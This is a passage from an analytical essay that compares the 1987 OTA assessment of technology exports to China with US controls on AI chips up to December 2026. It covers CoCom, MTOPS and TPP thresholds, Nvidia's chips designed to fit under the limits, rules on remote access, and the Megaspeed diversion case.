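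The affair was consistent with OTA's finding that it had little hard evidence of allied governments evading the rules, because the companies had deceived their governments. But a serious violation had gone undetected for years, so the finding was not very reassuring. In response, Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports, and in 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on both companies.

The sale also illustrated OTA's distinction between the Soviet Union and China. Soviet shipyards already built advanced submarines, so they could use better machine tools to remove a particular weakness without having to copy the tools. How much the tools contributed is uncertain, because the Soviet Navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the tools arrived. China too would be able to gain more from a single purchase as its industry developed.

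### Restoring controls after 1989

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military exchanges within days. The suspension interrupted an American programme to modernise the electronics of China's F-8 fighter, and China cancelled the programme the following year. Congress enacted wider sanctions in February 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997) lists the suspension of export licences for satellites, munitions and crime-control equipment among the measures.

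The American system had adapted quickly, as OTA had said it could. But the government was mostly halting new sales and further concessions, which was easier than reversing earlier liberalisation would have been. The 1990 law required the President to oppose any further easing of CoCom's controls on China, but it left the existing green zone in place. Civilian computers could still go to China under licence, and presidents could waive the satellite ban in the national interest, which they repeatedly did.

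CoCom helped the United States maintain this position because any member could block a relaxation of the rules. The United States lost that power when the members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed CoCom's main purpose. OTA had considered exempting China from CoCom's review as a reward for continued good relations. Instead, the review ended because of the Soviet collapse, while American sanctions on China were still in force.

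The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information about some exports and refusals, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's sale. The arrangement does not single out China. A congressional committee later urged the United States to seek binding international controls, but the other members did not agree to them. OTA had correctly warned that allied review would be hard to restore, but it understated the difficulty by calling it "awkward".

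### The computer sales of 1997

The Clinton administration had meanwhile loosened the American rules on computers. By then, officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) instead of by processing data rate. From early 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer to China or Russia only if it exceeded 7,000 MTOPS for a civilian buyer or 2,000 for a military one. For computers between those speeds, the exporter itself had to determine whether its customer was civilian.

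Some companies made mistakes under the looser export rules. Early in 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had acquired American computers, which came from Silicon Graphics and IBM. Later that year American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold through a Hong Kong dealer had reached a military research institute in Changsha. China returned the computer. American companies had sold several dozen other high-performance computers to China under the same rules, and the government had little information about how the buyers were using them.

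These were mostly commercial servers containing several processors. They ran at speeds that only supercomputers had reached ten years earlier. OTA had foreseen this when it wrote about combining smaller machines. But the safeguards OTA had proposed for a supercomputer were impractical for these servers, because no company could station technicians beside every one it sold.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and certain other countries. Officials then had ten days to ask for a full licence application. In June 1998 the House created a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate transfers to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee examined high-performance computers and nuclear weapons know-how as well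 as satellites, and approved its report unanimously.

Congress again tightened American controls within months, but this time the restriction soon lost much of its force because the government repeatedly raised its thresholds as ordinary computers became faster. By early 2002 the limit had reached 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. Keeping the older limit would have meant controlling machines that many countries were selling to ordinary businesses.

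### Which forecasts held?

OTA's economic and military forecasts were mostly sound for the period up to 2000.

| What OTA expected in 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China could quadruple its 1980 output by 2000 | Its economy had more than quadrupled by 1995 |
| China would have about 4.4 per cent of world exports by 2000 | Its share of goods exports was about 3.9 per cent |
| Chinese exports would compete little with American products over 15 years | This largely held until about 2000; competition rose sharply after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 |
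| China would not be a military superpower by 2000 | It was still far behind the United States |
| China had little chance of catching either superpower militarily within 30 years | In 2017 it spent well under half as much as the United States on defence, but over three times as much as Russia |

The political forecasts were less accurate. OTA expected Chinese and American interests to move closer over the next 10 to 15 years, but much of their common ground was opposition to the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. OTA's overall expectation was too hopeful, but it had correctly identified Taiwan as the main long-term threat to good relations.

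OTA also thought China was unlikely to buy complete weapons systems abroad, because they cost too much and China preferred to acquire technology. During the 1990s, however, China bought fighters, submarines and destroyers from Russia, whose arms industry badly needed customers. OTA had said that importing modern weapons would be the quickest way for China to strengthen its forces, but it had not foreseen a supplier so willing to sell them.

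China eventually made the Spey engine itself, but it did not certify a domestic version until the early 2000s, more than 25 years after buying the technology. OTA was therefore right that China had difficulty assimilating foreign technology, and that this difficulty was temporary.

The report's central judgement, that civilian technology could be sold at moderate risk, is harder to assess. OTA expected these sales together to have a noticeable effect on China's military production by 2000. Chinese weapons did improve, but Russian equipment, China's own research and its rapid economic growth all contributed. Much of the civilian technology was also available from Japan and Europe. Isolating the effect of American sales would require knowing what Chinese factories and laboratories did with particular machines, and the United States seldom had the access to find out.

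## How do the debates of 1987 compare with those over AI chips?

Since 2022 American officials have again been deciding how much computing power China may buy, this time mainly as chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Chinese and American think tanks have both compared the new controls with CoCom. The arguments resemble those of the 1980s, but that does not show that today's officials were following the 1987 report. The methods of measuring computer speed have a more continuous history than the arguments do.

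### From bits per second to chip scores

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's licensing office, sets out how officials calculated MTOPS, the measure that replaced the processing data rate. They worked out how many millions of calculations a processor could complete in a second, then adjusted for the length of the numbers:

score = rate × (1/3 + length in bits ÷ 96)

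The adjustment is 1 for 64-bit numbers, two-thirds for 32-bit numbers and a half for 16-bit numbers. A 32-bit computer that takes two microseconds for a floating-point addition, and longer for a multiplication, completes half a million additions a second, which the adjustment reduces to a score of a third of one MTOPS. Doubling its floating-point speed doubles the score, whereas under the older formula the same improvement might have raised the score by only a fifth.

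The 1994 rule also discounted extra processors. When processors did not share memory, the rule counted the fastest in full, the next 31 at no more than three-quarters of their speed, and the rest at smaller fractions, down to 30 per cent. A machine with 256 identical processors of this kind therefore counted as about 130 processors. The rule did not add together the speeds of computers joined only by an ordinary local network.

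The same rule raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. Ten years later, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, adopted a performance measure that counted only floating-point calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more.

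That measure suits scientific simulation, but AI models can use much shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020, performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Since 2023, American chip rules have used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits and takes the highest result. For the A100, 312 × 16 gives 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same score.

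### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

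Two rules from 2026 changed the system again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Together with the earlier controls, they produce this position:

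| Transaction | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Direct export to China of chips already on sale in the US, below 21,000 TPP and with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Export to China of controlled chips above those limits | Presumption of denial |
| Re-export of controlled chips to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
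| Export of controlled chips to a Chinese company's site outside China | Presumption of denial |
| Supply of controlled chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power | Licence required, with case-by-case review |
| Export of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, except for qualifying American companies |

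A presumption of denial means that officials expect to refuse export license applications. This policy resembles the red zone of the 1980s, except that the government now publishes it.

The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. Exporters who want case-by-case review must show that the sale will not delay American orders. For each chip model, they can send China no more than half as much computing power as they have shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the chips cannot go to military users.

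### Setting a limit that sellers can design around

OTA had wanted officials to plan increases in the green zone's limits, but in later years officials often had to raise them because of ordinary products. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that the 2002 limit, for example, matched a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

Nvidia designed AI chips specifically to stay within the export limits. The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. In 2023 the government dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance relative to a chip's area, so that companies could not avoid the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones.

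Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a further threshold of 2,400, but its fast memory still made it useful for running trained models. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and the January 2026 rule limits both memory bandwidth and arithmetic performance.

The spectrum analysers that OTA studied were general-market products that happened to fall on either side of a limit. China's market for AI chips became large enough to justify special models, so each published limit served partly as a specification for designing them. Vague rules would make it harder to design chips to fit the limits, but exporters in the 1980s complained about that kind of uncertainty.

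Data centre operators may also be able to rearrange their business around the new limit on remote access, which applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" that pool their resources. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers.

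Supporters of strict controls oppose raising the limits as American chips improve, because they want China to fall further behind. The January 2026 rule loosened the limits, though it tied Chinese purchases to American supply. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write restrictions on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months.

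### Controls without a CoCom

In 1987 OTA suggested dropping unilateral controls if the allies would not adopt them. Sceptics make a similar argument today. Galeev and Sastry report that Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river". They argue that CoCom at least brought the leading technological powers together regularly, whereas the United States must now build a coalition after the competition has begun. Some possible partners, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, have large commercial interests in China.

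Supporters of the chip controls can answer that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. The United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. This goes further than the re-export controls that annoyed its allies in the 1980s, because it can cover products that have never been in the United States.

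The 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, is a Cold War example of a narrow agreement among suppliers. The two governments agreed to coordinate sales, including sales to countries outside the communist bloc. Japan sometimes favored stricter controls than the United States did. When the United States raised its threshold under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and accepted only 1,500. Two governments could settle such a dispute more easily than all the members of CoCom could.

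Chip controls need cooperation at more stages of production. Governments have to control the finished chips, the machines that make them, and the factories that accept Chinese designs. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC may have made millions of AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei despite the restrictions. The November 2026 rule tightened checks on such orders. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which, according to McGuire, would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an important type of chipmaking equipment. ASML is Dutch, so the measure would test how far an ally would accept an American decision about its exports.

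CoCom's record does not settle the argument. Galeev and Sastry say at one point that it worked and at another that its results were mixed even in favourable conditions. McLoughlin and Fergusson see evidence of its effect in the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War. But that backwardness also had domestic causes, because Soviet organisations wasted some of the technology they obtained. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

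### Finding out who uses the computers

American officials in the 1970s and 1980s relied on safeguards such as the technician stationed with the Cyber 172. These safeguards became harder to apply as exports grew, and China did not let American officials check exports after delivery until 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding, some for computers that no longer needed controls. The official also testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines.

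In 2022, the government announced that it might penalize such refusals by tightening restrictions on companies when a foreign government prevented end-use checks, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. But this penalty cannot help officials find chips whose location they do not know. Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird have therefore proposed a registry of AI chips, an idea that Galeev and Sastry support. A registry would help inspectors find missing chips, but it would not show what the others were computing.

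The controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has drawn more attention to these gaps. American investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese customers. In October 2023 the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly incorporated Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider.

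Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, yet it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and obtained financing to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers could ship them without a licence because Megaspeed was nominally a Singapore company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it continued to receive chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire suggests that some of these chips may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker. American controls do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

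Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for where his customers resold Nvidia's products. The hearing did not establish how many chips reached Chinese users or whether Nvidia knowingly ignored warning signs. The Commerce Department had added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist in November.

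The Toshiba affair involved a false description of the machines, whereas the central allegation in the Megaspeed case is that the paperwork concealed who controlled the buyer. Better technical measurements would not have exposed such concealment. The new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries lets officials examine buyers before chips leave, although officials will still depend partly on what companies tell them.

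Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing or owning them, by renting time in foreign data centres. OTA had suggested leaving remote connections out of any supercomputer sold to China, but cloud computing depends on them. The November rule therefore restricts the rental of computing power above 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already provide more than this must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

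In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule's purpose as aligning controls on remote use with those on shipments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. Officials may find that exemption hard to police because the same chips can train other kinds of models, a problem the Burroughs computer also posed in 1975.

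### Trading chips for concessions

OTA thought the United States could exchange technology for concessions in a few important cases, preferably in private. The Trump administration tried this more publicly in 2025. In July it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25 per cent.

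Only the magnet agreement closely resembles the bargaining OTA described, because it involved a concession from China. A share of revenue benefits the US Treasury but does not change Chinese policy. The conditions in the January 2026 rule protect American supply and exclude military users, but they require nothing of the Chinese government.

China also has more to bargain with than it did in 1987, because it can restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. OTA had worried that China would turn to other suppliers. Now the Chinese government is trying to do without American chips, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. An offer of American chips is worth less to a government that wants its companies to buy domestic ones.

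### A stronger buyer and a rival

In 1987 American officials valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so a stronger China had some strategic benefit. The United States now regards China as its main rival, and the November 2026 rule refers to AI that could help develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. Few people still argue that exports would strengthen a useful partner.

Another reassurance in 1987 was that China had difficulty absorbing foreign technology. The Office of Technology Assessment found "little evidence" that imported dual-use technology had contributed significantly to China's military modernisation. It considered the education of some 17,000 Chinese students and scholars in the United States one of the most effective forms of technology transfer. China can now recruit specialists from companies such as ASML and TSMC, and its own companies design AI chips and train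 advanced models, so it can benefit from imported chips immediately. It may still waste some computing power, since Galeev and Sastry report that companies and local governments stockpile chips inefficiently.

The unit of control has changed too. The 1994 rule ignored computers connected by an ordinary network, but developers now train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Because a steady flow of smuggled chips can supply a large data centre, the total number diverted matters more than any single sale, and officials have a reason to count total computing power, as the remote-access rule does.

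Both sides of the current debate accept that American chips are valuable to China but draw different conclusions. Huang and other critics of tighter controls argue that restrictions push China towards self-reliance, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with investment in American innovation. Supporters of strict controls, including the American AI developer Anthropic, believe that the United States has limited time to use its lead. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too.

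Rhodium Group estimated how much larger American computing capacity would be in 2030 than the total available to Chinese firms. In its permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
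|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

These scenarios leave much room for error, but they show why the two sides can accept that controls have an effect and still disagree. Strict controls make the greatest difference if China struggles to make its own chips. If the controls also spur Chinese production, as critics predict, much of that advantage disappears by 2030.

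Strict enforcement would raise the American advantage from six times to twelve in 2027, before Chinese factories could do much to respond. That early gain would be most valuable if AI systems soon became able to build their own successors and gave the leading country a decisive advantage. If such progress came gradually, China's capacity to make chips in the 2030s would matter more.
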